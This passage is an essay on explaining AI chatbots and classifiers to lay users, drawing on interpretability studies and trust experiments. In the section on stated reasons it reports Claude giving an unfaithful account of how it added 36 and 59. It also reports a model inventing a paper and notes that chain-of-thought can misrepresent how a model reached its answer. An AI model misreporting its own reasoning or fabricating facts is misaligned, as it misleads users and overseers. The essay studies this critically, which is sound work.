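Other researchers have therefore looked for planning in models that anyone can download. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 of them. They measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between lines ending in words with two different rhyme sounds, such as "sick" and "pain", and added this difference to the model's activity at the end of a first line. The second line then usually rhymed with the new sound about as often as it would normally have rhymed with the old one. On its own, this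 is weak evidence of planning, because changing the activity at the rhyming word may have the same effect as giving the model a different word to read.

Their other test is more convincing. They took second lines that a model had written, deleted the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the final word again. Nothing now indicated that the line had to rhyme, but every model still supplied the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words must have been leading towards it.

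Some studies found much less planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports that the Qwen-3 models plan little in couplets, even though the larger ones rhyme more than half the time. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), Jacopin repeated Anthropic's intervention on two small models. It had no effect at the line break and worked only at the last position before the model's output, which suggests little planning ahead. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers to detect the coming rhyme from a model's internal activity. In the Gemma-3 family, the classifiers did better at the line break than just after it, by 0.11 in the smallest model and 0.38 in the largest. A model can evidently rhyme without much planning, and larger models seem to plan more.

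### What listeners conclude

Someone who hears that a chatbot only predicts the next word may draw any of these four conclusions:

1. It can state falsehoods fluently.
2. It only copies what it has read.
3. It cannot plan.
4. It cannot solve new problems.

The conclusion about falsehoods is correct, and the explanation supports it well, since a sentence can be likely without being true. But the explanation doesn't tell users when to be suspicious. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude treats a question as one it can't answer by default, and that features for familiar names can switch this default off. In one case, the model recognised a researcher's name and then made up a paper by that person. This suggests being careful when a chatbot gives details about someone who is known but not famous, which is a more useful warning than the brother's.

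Chatbots can reproduce a nursery rhyme from memory, but they can do more than copy. They can also continue patterns of invented words. In Shanahan's example, a model that has seen "brink, brank" lead to "brunk" will complete "crick, crack" with "cruck". On his web page *Large Language Models*, he says he wouldn't have anticipated such an ability from training on next-word prediction. If an expert who understood the training task wouldn't have anticipated this, a lay person can't be expected to infer from the same explanation what chatbots are unable to do.

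Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the sum, while another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produce 95. One of these features was also active when the model predicted the next entry in a table of astronomical measurements, though the prompt didn't ask it to add anything.

The rhyme experiments show that at least some models can plan, though planning one line of verse is very different from planning a month's work. Chatbots can also write out a plan and then follow it, because each new token depends on the text so far. Maar and colleagues cite studies that found this kind of planning limited. They also cite an argument that a system that takes constant time per token can't be reasoning in a principled way on its own. That argument is weaker when a model writes hundreds of intermediate steps before it answers.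 How well a particular chatbot plans has to be tested, because it can't be deduced from the training task.

Results in mathematics contradict the claim that next-word predictors can't solve new problems. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, which was a gold-medal score. The organisers choose new problems every year and expect full proofs, so the models had no published answers to copy.

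These models had far more than next-word training, so their success doesn't show what that training achieves alone. Their success is also poor evidence about a chatbot's advice on moles, because medical advice from a chatbot doesn't come with a proof that others can check.

The brother would therefore be right to tell his sister to check the chatbot's answers, but he has given her no good reason to ignore them. She would learn more from finding out how often it answers questions like hers correctly.

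### A better explanation

The word "only" causes most of the trouble, but without it the explanation would still omit the later training. Piper suggests describing chatbots as machines for interpreting text and identifying the response their creators would most approve of. Her version covers the later training and gives users a further reason for caution, since people can approve of a false answer. However, "interpreting" may encourage readers to attribute a mind to the machine, which worries Shanahan, and readers could miss that it can produce false answers that sound confident.

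*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends describing the whole system that people use, including its tools. GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. An explanation that covered only next-word training would not reveal this difference.

A company could put this on its help page: "This chatbot writes its answers one word at a time. It learned first by predicting the next word in a huge amount of human writing, and then from scores that people and programs gave its answers. It can solve some problems it has never seen before, but it can also write something false as smoothly as something true, so check anything important." If the chatbot can search the web, the company should mention that too.

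This version leaves out tokens, probabilities and the rhyme experiments. None of these would change what the woman does about her mole, so it does fairly well by Sullivan's standard for omissions. It doesn't mention planning, because whether a model plans depends on the model and the task, but it no longer gives anyone a reason to rule planning out. Its main disadvantage is its length. The brother is unlikely to recite a whole paragraph to his sister, but he could tell her, "It learned by predicting words, and it can sound right when it's wrong."

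## Explaining a system by its goals and reasons

The woman could also ask the chatbot why it told her to see a doctor. It might answer that a growing mole can be a sign of melanoma and that it wanted to keep her safe. An explanation of behaviour by beliefs and goals, which people often give for their own actions, is called an *intentional explanation*. Users of AI systems form such explanations from what they observe, researchers write them after studying a model, and chatbots produce them on request. The evidence for the same explanation can differ greatly depending on which of these sources it came from.

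### How people explain a self-driving car

Many people explain a machine's behavior by its purpose even when asked only to describe it. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 54 people watched short animated videos of traffic and answered questions about the actions of a blue car. In one video, the car slows down at a corner where a building blocks the view, turns right and stops for pedestrians. The researchers called it a "self-driving car" for half the participants and a "car" for the others. When the researchers asked only for a description, 138 of the 361 answers still contained phrases of purpose such as "wait to" or "in order to".

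Another 382 people rated the explanations. The more an explanation seemed to mention the car's goals or intentions, the better they thought it was, and no other feature they judged predicted their ratings as well. One explanation, that the car acted "to obey traffic laws and maintain the safety of the pedestrians", scored 4.8 out of 5. It made no detectable difference whether the writer had been explaining a self-driving car or an ordinary one.

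Some prompts asked how the situation had influenced the car. The answers, which mentioned things like pedestrians or a sharp turn, scored as well as answers about the car's goal. Answers about what would have made the car act differently scored slightly lower, perhaps because they didn't directly explain why it had stopped.

All these ratings measure how good an explanation seems. The cars were animations, so participants inferred the purposes from what they saw, and nobody could compare an explanation with the software of a real car. The raters said whether an explanation let them judge when to trust the car, but they were never asked to predict what the car would do next. People evidently find explanations that cite a purpose natural and satisfying, but on Nguyen's account of clarity, they could feel this way without understanding the car at all.

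### Zerilli's argument that reasons can be enough

The philosopher John Zerilli thinks that intentional explanations can do more than satisfy people. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, asks what someone needs to know to assess whether an automated decision about her was justified. His argument has four premises:

1. A machine that takes over a human decision-maker's job should meet the same standards of explanation, unless there is a good reason to treat it differently.
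2. People generally accept beliefs and goals as a sufficient explanation of a human decision. Nobody scans the brains of councillors to find out why they banned tall buildings.
3. Such explanations work because they are short enough to understand and let people predict what the decision-maker will do in other cases.
4. Researchers can produce explanations of neural networks that have both of these properties.

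He concludes that an intentional explanation is often enough to assess a decision, even though it does not describe the network's mechanism and leaves out most of what the network does.

Zerilli takes Dennett's intentional stance towards networks, without claiming that they have minds. He uses "beliefs" for whatever plays the same role in explaining a network that beliefs play in explaining a person. Suppose a network rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Its "beliefs" include the facts it receives about a prisoner, such as his age, and the generalisations it learned in training. If it had learned only that prisoners over 21 with very serious offences are high risk, anyone could predict that it would rate an 18-year-old as low risk. If it had instead learned to link high risk with being Hispanic and having a sibling once convicted for union picketing, a prisoner could challenge his score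 in court without knowing anything about the network's layers or weights.

Prediction matters because it tests the explanation. A reason explains a decision only if it influenced that decision, and if it did, it should help people predict similar decisions. Zerilli adds that prediction alone is not enough, since someone could copy a system's behaviour perfectly without knowing why it behaves that way.

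His clearest example is a network that distinguished wolves from huskies. LIME, a method that highlights influential parts of an input, showed that the network relied on the snow in the background, because the wolves in its training photographs mostly stood in snow. "It believes that snow means wolf" is a very short explanation, and anyone who knows what a wolf is can see that the reason is bad. The explanation lets people assess the decision and, in this case, conclude that they should not trust it.

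But someone had to discover that the network relied on snow before anyone could write that sentence. An outside observer might have said, correctly, that the network was trying to recognise wolves, but this would not have revealed the fault. Zerilli concedes that the goals of such networks are rather trivial compared with what they have learned. "It tries to be helpful" has the same weakness, because it gives a chatbot's goal but leaves out its beliefs. Zerilli's argument supports explanations of what a system has learned to rely on, which are hard to obtain for opaque systems.

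Even a correct reason may not be enough. One medical system learned that pneumonia patients with asthma recovered unusually often. The explanation "It believes that asthma lowers the risk" is short and predicts the system's output, but it doesn't help a doctor decide whether to send such patients home. They probably recovered because hospitals treated them more aggressively, and sending them home would have denied them that treatment. Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need a deeper explanation, for instance when a correlation makes no sense to them or when engineers have to repair a fault.

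An explanation can also predict a system's outputs well and still give the wrong reason for them. Zerilli considers a risk model that uses age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race, but does not use race itself. An explanation that cited race might predict the model's scores, which Zerilli thinks would make it valuable, though somewhat misleading. But a prisoner who relied on it might ask the court to delete race from the data, and his score would stay the same. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to test an explanation on cases where the possible reasons predict different scores, such as prisoners of different races with the same age and record.

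### Whether we ask no more of human decision-makers

Zerilli's premise about equal standards rests on two similarities. The machine does a job that a person used to do, and the person's brain is about as hard to follow as the network. So anyone who says that no opaque system should be allowed to make decisions about people has to explain why human judges should be allowed to make them.

However, people rely on more than a judge's stated reasons. She has legal training, she may have to defend her reasoning in public, and a higher court can overturn her decision. When people suspect an employer of discrimination, they often compare his decisions across many applicants, because his stated reasons are unlikely to reveal it. Treating a network the same way would mean giving people a record of its decisions as well as its stated reasons, and making someone answerable for its mistakes.

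The standard is also hard to apply. Zerilli says that explanations of a network should predict its decisions at least as well as human reasons predict human decisions, but admits that it may be impossible to measure how faithful human reasons are. If human reasons predict decisions poorly, an explanation of a network could meet the standard while predicting poorly too. In that case, it might be better to raise the standard for people than to accept poor explanations of networks.

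In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, who works on the mathematics of genetics, point out that people also share much with each other that they do not share with a network. Humans have the same kind of brain and body and the same evolutionary history, so one person can fill in much of what another leaves unsaid. When a dermatologist says she is worried about a ragged edge, her patient can safely assume that a ruler in the picture did not influence her, but the same assumption about the skin app could be false.

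Zerilli notes that a parole officer may secretly be a prisoner's friend, whereas a network that only assigns risk scores is too simple to have a hidden motive. This is an advantage of the scoring systems he was writing about, but it doesn't mean that people can take a chatbot's account of itself at face value.

### Questioning an AI system as one questions a person

Chater and Myers nevertheless think that human conversation is a good model for dealing with opaque AI. They accept that a chatbot's justification may have no reliable connection to how it produced its answer, but reply that people's justifications are often no better. People *confabulate*, meaning they make up plausible reasons for their choices without realising it, because they cannot observe the real causes. Social life works anyway because people test what others tell them.

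They propose that people keep testing AI systems in similar ways while using them. A user can ask for a justification, ask what the system would say if an assumption changed, compare its answers to related questions, and cross-examine it about contradictions. The woman might ask, "Would you still send me to a doctor if the mole had not grown?" If the chatbot says no, she might point out that yesterday it recommended seeing a doctor about a mole that had not changed.

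When she asks the chatbot about growth, it only makes another statement about itself. She would learn more by changing the description and seeing whether the advice changes. Suppose she describes the growing mole in ten new conversations, and the chatbot recommends a doctor every time. In another ten, she leaves out the growth, and it recommends a doctor in nine. Mentioning growth evidently made little difference to the advice, whatever the chatbot said about its reasons. This experiment tests the chatbot's behaviour, so the result doesn't depend on whether the chatbot describes itself accurately.

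A user learns more when a system fails these checks than when it passes them. If a chatbot contradicts itself, at least one of its answers must be wrong, but it can also be consistent by repeating the same mistake. Chater and Myers admit that a capable system could pass every check and still be unreliable, or could even be trying to deceive its users. They also count it in a system's favour if it corrects itself when challenged. But a chatbot that gave way to every objection would also seem to be correcting itself, so a user should sometimes object to an answer she knows is right.

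The checks also take time and some knowledge of the subject. Chater and Myers still see a need to study how models work internally, especially for safety. Their proposal best suits everyday trust, and it works only for systems that can hold a conversation.

### Reasons, counterfactuals and confidence

The skin app cannot answer questions, so its designers would have to decide in advance what to tell its users. In *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, Dorsch and Moll (2024) recommend that a system give a reason for its output, a counterfactual and a confidence level. The app might display, "Possible melanoma, because the edge is ragged. With a smooth edge, the result would have been 'No sign of concern'. Confidence: 80%."

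Dorsch and Moll mainly have in mind professionals who know their own field but little about machine learning, such as social workers who decide whether to investigate possible child abuse. These professionals already give reasons, compare cases and say how sure they are, and an AI system's explanations should fit those habits. Dorsch and Moll call such a system an "epistemic quasi-partner". It contributes knowledge as a colleague would but bears none of a colleague's responsibility, so users should trust its information without crediting it with a good character. They reject the simpler idea of making machines seem human, because doing so could win people's trust by exploiting their bias towards anything that looks and talks like them.

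They support their view with experiments in which people guess whether someone earns over $50,000 a year and then see a model's prediction. In a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues, a sentence giving the model's confidence was more helpful than a bar chart of each input's influence for judging when to follow the model. But neither made people's final answers significantly more accurate, because the model had low confidence in much the same cases that people were unsure about. A statement of confidence is also useful only if it is accurate. The app should be correct for about 80 of every 100 moles for which it displays "Confidence: 80%".

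Dorsch and Moll's objection to explaining when a system makes mistakes is less convincing. They point out that people rely on cars without knowing the technical conditions under which the engine would fail to start. That shows that people trust machines without such knowledge, but not that their trust is always justified. A patient with dark skin needs to know that the app misses many melanomas on skin like hers, and the three-part message above would not include that.

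To simplify their comparison of theories, Dorsch and Moll also judge explanations by how much they raise perceived trustworthiness, and assume that the machine cannot lie or intentionally mislead. But an explanation can mislead unintentionally. For example, "Because the edge is ragged" would fit a doctor's habits even if the app had responded to a ruler. In *John Dorsch*, a report on one of Dorsch's talks, Peleška and Krutský (2025) therefore add a fidelity condition, which requires an explanation to be *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its output.

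### When the stated reason is not the cause

The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 also asked it how it had reached 95. Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The trace had instead shown it combining an estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit.

Other language models don't seem to add the way people are taught in school either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as points on a kind of helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating these curves.

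Claude's answer was a good justification, because anyone can check that 6 and 9 make 15 and that carrying the 1 leads to 95. But it was an unfaithful explanation of what the model had done, and it could mislead people about other sums. The schoolbook method works for numbers of any length, so someone who believed the explanation would expect Claude to add twenty-digit numbers as reliably as two-digit ones. Claude had instead combined an estimate with a last digit, and that method may not be as reliable for longer numbers.

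The mismatch probably arises because the model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions, while its ability to add developed separately during training. People's accounts of their own thinking can also be wrong, as Chater and Myers stress, but someone who adds 36 and 60 and then subtracts 1 can usually say that she did so. Evidence that people confabulate about some choices does not show that their accounts are always as unreliable as a model's.

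A model's stated reasons are sometimes faithful. The same researchers told Claude about a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain below the ribs, then asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested disturbed vision and explained that the case looked like pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia were active inside the model, although the question did not contain the word. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude's most likely answer changed to loss of appetite, which would fit a problem with the gallbladder or bile ducts.

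In that case, the stated reason matched something that influenced the answer. The explanation was still incomplete, since many other features were active too, and the researchers warn against trusting a model's medical answers because of one example. A user who sees only the two replies cannot tell that the explanation of the diagnosis was largely faithful and the explanation of the sum was not.

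The woman with the mole can still use the chatbot's reason without knowing whether it is faithful. If the reason is that growth is a warning sign, she can check this on a health service's website or with a pharmacist. If the claim is true, she has a good reason to see a doctor, whatever happened inside the model. She should not infer that the chatbot's answer in the next case will take growth into account, or that this answer took into account everything else she told it.

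### Displayed reasoning and deference

Many chatbots now display reasons without being asked. A "reasoning" model writes intermediate text, called its *chain of thought*, and uses it to produce the final answer. This text can improve the answer by letting the model do more computation. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) points out that it doesn't always represent how the model arrived at its answer. Users often see less than the full text, perhaps only a summary by a smaller model or a label such as "evaluating".

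Lack and colleagues argue that such displays encourage people to defer to a system, which means giving its judgement more weight than their own. A sequence such as "First I consider the symptoms, then I revise my assumption" resembles a person thinking carefully, which makes the system seem able to take over a difficult judgement. To defer, people must also believe that the system knows more than they do, since they wouldn't ask just any thoughtful person about a medicine dose. Computers' reputation for precision and objectivity encourages this belief.

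The argument is plausible, but Lack and colleagues did not test it experimentally, and they say that displayed reasoning does not *necessarily* increase deference. Much of the evidence they cite comes from other kinds of explanation. In one study of medical AI, some participants saw explanations that conflicted with known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, Xu and colleagues gave people several kinds of explanation, including some by language models. Lay participants, who were in the same position as the woman with the mole, were more inclined to follow wrong advice, while experienced doctors resisted it better.

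Lack and colleagues conclude that asking models to give users reasons should be actively discouraged, whereas Chater and Myers recommend it. The value of asking depends largely on what users do with the answer. A user can learn something by looking up the claim about growth, or by changing her description to see whether the advice changes. If she only reads a page of careful-looking steps and feels reassured, she learns very little and may be worse off than if she had seen only the answer. Most people have no time to test every reply, so the worry about deference matters more for everyday use.

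Faithful reasoning would not remove the worry entirely. Lack and colleagues note that an explanation can accurately describe how a model reached a wrong answer, and people may still accept that answer. Like London, Lack and colleagues would rather have doctors rely on good clinical studies.

### When goals and reasons predict well

Sometimes the only practical way to predict a system is by its goal. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, gives the example of Lee Sedol, the champion who played the board game Go against the program AlphaGo. Lee could not work out AlphaGo's next move from its code or weights, so he had to ask what a rational opponent would do to win.

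This works well for games because the goal is precise, the rules limit the options and the program is very good at winning. Zerilli reports Dennett's estimate that a chess player who ranks all 20 or 30 legal moves from most to least rational can expect a computer to choose one of the top four or so. But the prediction depends on the player's skill. AlphaGo surprised Lee with a move that looked irrational to him, so knowing its goal did not help him foresee it.

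Goals are especially useful for predicting what a system will do when circumstances change. Gyevnar and colleagues note that someone who intends to drive home will still get there by another road if the usual one is closed. Knowing that she is going home lets us predict where she will end up, even when a description of her usual turns would be wrong. The same holds for a self-driving car that can plan a new route.

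An intentional explanation is misleading when a system lacks the abilities that people associate with having a goal. Bridewell points out that people expect anyone with an intention to stick to it, notice obstacles and try other means. If a robot cannot open a door, they expect it to look for another way or ask for help. He thinks voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa frustrate people partly because they don't meet these expectations. A useful way to test the claim that a system "is trying to do X" is therefore to block its usual way of doing X and see whether it finds another.

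The skin app would fail this test. A person trying to find melanomas would ask for a better picture if the first was blurred, and would ignore a ruler in the picture. The app scores whatever picture it receives, including any ruler in it. Finding melanomas is its makers' goal, and "the app is trying to find melanomas" predicts its behaviour only in the cases where its training succeeded. "It treats ragged edges and rulers as signs of cancer" is also an intentional explanation, but a much better one, because a patient can use it to predict a mistake.

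"It tries to be helpful" is a better explanation for a chatbot. If the woman writes that she can't get an appointment this week, the chatbot will probably suggest a walk-in clinic or a pharmacist, as a helpful person would. But a helpful person who didn't know the answer would usually say so, and a chatbot may make one up. She can therefore use the explanation to predict fairly well what kind of reply she will get, but not whether it will be true.

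## What experiments show about plain explanations and trust

Suppose a patient reads the skin app's help page and rates her trust in the app at 6 out of 7. Her rating doesn't show whether the page was good, because readers of a misleading page might give the same one. A better test is whether readers follow the app more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers can measure this by subtracting the share of wrong outputs that people follow from the share of right outputs that they follow.

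Suppose patients without a help page follow 60% of the app's right verdicts and 60% of its wrong ones, a difference of zero. One help page raises both figures to 80%, so the difference stays at zero. With a second page, patients follow 80% of the right verdicts and 40% of the wrong ones, a difference of 40 points. The first page may still help, because people who follow a mostly reliable app more often will make more correct decisions, but an advertisement could have the same effect.

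Many experiments have measured only how much people say they trust a system. Most have also tested something other than a help page, such as a reason displayed beside a single output, so their results may not apply to help pages.

### Asking people how much they trust

In one experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had someone ask library visitors for permission to use the copying machine before them. When the person wanted to copy five pages, 60% of visitors agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

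Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. Ten people got no explanations. Ten got real ones, for instance that the app used the mother's age, weight and height to calculate her calorie intake. The other ten got empty ones, for instance that they should enter these details "because the algorithm takes them into account".

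| Number of people out of 10 who... | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The empty explanations produced almost as much trust as the real ones. Six people in the real-explanation group agreed *strongly* that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three in the empty-explanation group. With so few people, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance, and Eiband and colleagues report the answers without statistical tests. All 30 participants had a background in IT, so they were not really lay people.

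One of the empty explanations also contained a promise that users would get the best result from the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. All four people who chose the salad after reading this said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise may have influenced them more than the mere presence of a reason.

Later work only partly supports the finding. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people use an AI's help to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants saw "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI made its predictions. Fewer of these participants followed the AI. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated the accuracy of a picture-sorting system when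 its explanations made little sense to them.

People evidently do sometimes notice what an explanation says. Perhaps it helps if they have their own opinion to compare it with, as they do about a song or a picture, but not about how many calories a stranger needs. If so, the woman with the mole is at a disadvantage, because she cannot judge the mole herself. To find out whether a help page's content matters, researchers should therefore compare the page with an empty one as well as with no page, as Eiband and colleagues recommend.

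Different readers may also respond to the same explanation in opposite ways. In *Social Explainability of AI*, Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues asked 350 people in Britain about a system that selects online advertisements. A "technical" explanation listed how much different factors had contributed to the choice of an advertisement, such as 30% for offline activity. "Social" explanations said that a regulator had certified the system, or that the company would not pass on the user's data. Some explanations combined a social statement with a short technical one, such as "This ad is shown to you because you have searched for carpentry tools earlier."

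Participants with the lowest digital skills trusted the system least after a technical explanation, while those with the highest skills trusted it most. The kind of explanation made little difference for people in the middle. Combined explanations led to more trust than purely social ones. Participants rated their own skills, and even the lowest group called theirs "satisfactory", so the study provides little evidence about people who struggle with computers.

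The larger problem is that participants could not find out whether the system selected advertisements well enough to deserve their trust, because the researchers showed them ready-made advertisements that it had not selected for them. The results show which explanations persuade which people. A company could use them to reassure its least skilled customers by mentioning a certificate, whether or not its system worked well. Kroeger and colleagues themselves caution that a system's ability to win trust need not reflect its trustworthiness.

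### Showing people that the answers vary

An interface can also show how a system works without describing it. A chatbot chooses each word partly at random, so it may give different answers to the same question, but users normally see only one. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, one GPT-4 answer to a question in some rounds and ten in others. The researchers expected the ten answers to make people trust the model more appropriately and see it as less human.

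The questionnaires showed no significant effect on trust or on how human the model seemed. With 19 participants, the study could detect only a large effect, and the comments suggest that opposing reactions may also have cancelled out. One participant said that varied answers showed the model had "no idea what it's talking about". Another thought the variety showed how knowledgeable it was, and a third found it very lifelike. One person said they would not even check the answers on Google when the answers agreed.

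Agreement among a model's replies is weak evidence that an answer is right if the model tends to repeat the same mistake. One question asked which of three women has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest child in her family and has a brother, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and also has a brother, and Olive has only a sister. The answer must be Clarissa, but eight of the ten replies that the researchers reproduce begin by naming Keira.

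These users correctly learned that the model's answers vary, but drew incompatible conclusions from it. Readers of a help page that says "the chatbot may answer differently each time" could do the same. The page would probably be more useful if it also told them how to respond, for example by checking any answer that changes and not treating a consistent answer as proven.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

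People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. They asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as crossbows, then had them write an explanation or apply their knowledge. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower. The illusion is stronger for how things work than for facts (such as the names of capitals) or procedures (such as baking a cake).

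Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether explanations of AI produce this illusion, first with 40 people in moderated sessions and then with 107 online workers. Participants played private lenders on a website where an AI system predicted whether borrowers would miss a payment. They saw 16 loan requests in a table, with each cell shaded by how much it had influenced the prediction.

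The shading came from SHAP, which takes the difference between a borrower's predicted risk and the average prediction and splits it among the borrower's features. If the average risk is 30% and one borrower's is 50%, SHAP might attribute the 20-point difference to a bad credit record (+15), living in a rural area (+8) and a university degree (−3). Each set of numbers explains a single decision, so participants had to work out from the 16 examples how the system behaved in general.

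When the researchers tested how well participants understood the system, participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding. The numbers make the system look simpler than it is, because one feature's effect can depend on the others. A bad credit record might add 15 points to one borrower's risk and only 2 to another's. Someone who has seen a few examples can name the important features and feel that she knows the rule.

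This experiment supports part of Nguyen's account of clarity. Participants felt they understood more than they could defend under questioning, but the study did not show that this feeling made them stop thinking. In 2023, Warren and colleagues found the same illusion with an AI system that predicted whether drivers were over the alcohol limit, so later work supports this finding more strongly than it supports the one about empty explanations.

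The illusion probably affects a help page's explanations of how the app works more than its facts or instructions. After reading "It looks for moles like the cancerous ones", people may overestimate how much they have understood. They can misremember a fact such as "It flagged only 12 of 20 melanomas on dark skin" or an instruction such as "do not rely on it if your skin is dark", but they are less likely to think they know more than it states.

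Asking overconfident people to explain a system could make them more modest about how well they understand it, but it would not by itself give them the knowledge they lack. After trying to explain the skin app to her brother, the patient might realise that she doesn't know what "like the cancerous ones" means, and she would still have to find out whether the app works on her skin.

### Following right and wrong answers

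Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how people used right and wrong answers. They told 308 participants that a language model called Theta would help them answer difficult factual questions. Theta was fictional, and the researchers had prepared its answers with real chatbots so that they could control whether each one was correct, whether it included supporting details, and whether it linked to sources.

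Supporting details made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Links to sources also made them more likely to accept right answers, though the effect was smaller, and less likely to accept wrong ones. Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people accepted those answers less often than wrong answers with no explanation.

The supporting details raised trust, and the sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. This is probably because a source gives users something outside the model to check, while a fluent paragraph only gives them more of the model's text. A chatbot's help page might therefore help users more by telling them to open the links than by describing how the model writes its replies.

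The danger is greatest when an explanation is meant to persuade. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 people AI answers with either honest explanations or persuasive explanations of wrong answers. Participants reported nearly the same trust in right and wrong answers, which shows that they distinguished the two very poorly. Most said they based their trust on the explanation, not on their own knowledge or their view of the AI system.

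Participants who were younger, had less formal education or already trusted AI highly were the most vulnerable. People were also easier to mislead on harder questions, and more easily misled about medicine and business than about mathematics and law. These results describe what can happen when someone sets out to deceive, so they don't show how often ordinary explanations mislead. But the patient with the mole would be in one of the riskier situations, because she has a medical question that she cannot answer herself.

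Professional experience may not solve the problem either. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested explanations of a system that predicts where crimes will occur. Twelve retired Dutch police officers and 180 people without experience of such systems chose between possible locations on a map, with the system's advice explained in words, in pictures, in both or not at all.

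The officers reported more trust when they saw words and pictures together, but they did not make better decisions. No form of explanation helped either group tell when to trust the system and when not to. The result for the officers is very uncertain because there were only 12 of them across four conditions, so only about three saw each kind of explanation. But a researcher who had asked them only about trust might have concluded that the combined explanation worked.

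### Machines, tools or companions

Experiments on explanations of single answers give only indirect evidence about the effect of a help page. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer by showing people short videos that introduced language models in general. Each of the three videos was less than five minutes long, and all had the same introduction, conclusion and primer on how the models learn from data.

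The rest of each video followed one of Dennett's stances. The "machine" video explained how a model produces text. The "tool" video explained what tasks the models are good for, and the "companion" video presented them as possible social partners with intentions of their own. In November 2024, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none. They then rated from 1 to 7 to what extent language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

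People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. They gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities such as reasoning (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), while everyone rated bodily capacities such as tiredness close to 1. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what it told them.

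Participants who saw more of a mind in the models did not trust them more. Trust in the models' outputs averaged 4.31 after the companion video and 4.77 after the tool video, with the other two groups in between. Explaining what a system is for produced the most trust, although the tool video did not show viewers how often a model was right.

The brother's remark that a chatbot "only predicts the next word" is like a very short version of the machine video, and he meant it to put his sister off. But people who had watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who had watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48), and were more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). Describing a mechanism evidently doesn't always make people more suspicious. Perhaps the word "only" lowers trust more than the description of the mechanism does.

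Watching any of the videos also made people more confident in their judgements about the models' mental capacities (4.95, versus 4.47 for those who watched none). The videos led people to different judgements about the same technology, so at least one of them did not justify the extra confidence.

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. They took Theta and the factual questions from Kim and colleagues. Each person answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Half of Theta's answers were right. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contained a contradiction, such as saying that people can dive there and then mentioning a complete ban on diving.

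The companion video again led people to credit the models with more mental capacities, but none of the videos changed how often people agreed with Theta, which was between 74% and 77% of the time in all four groups. Participants accepted about 71% of Theta's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, a difference of minus nine points by the subtraction above. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers suggest that people may have started with mistaken hunches. There is no sign that participants could recognise the right answers.

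Participants did notice contradictions. Overall, they agreed with 85% of Theta's consistent answers and 62% of its inconsistent ones, a drop of 23 points. Among those who had watched the machine video, which explained in a few minutes how a model produces text, agreement fell from 87% to 57%, a drop of 30 points. The video had apparently made them more alert to inconsistent answers.

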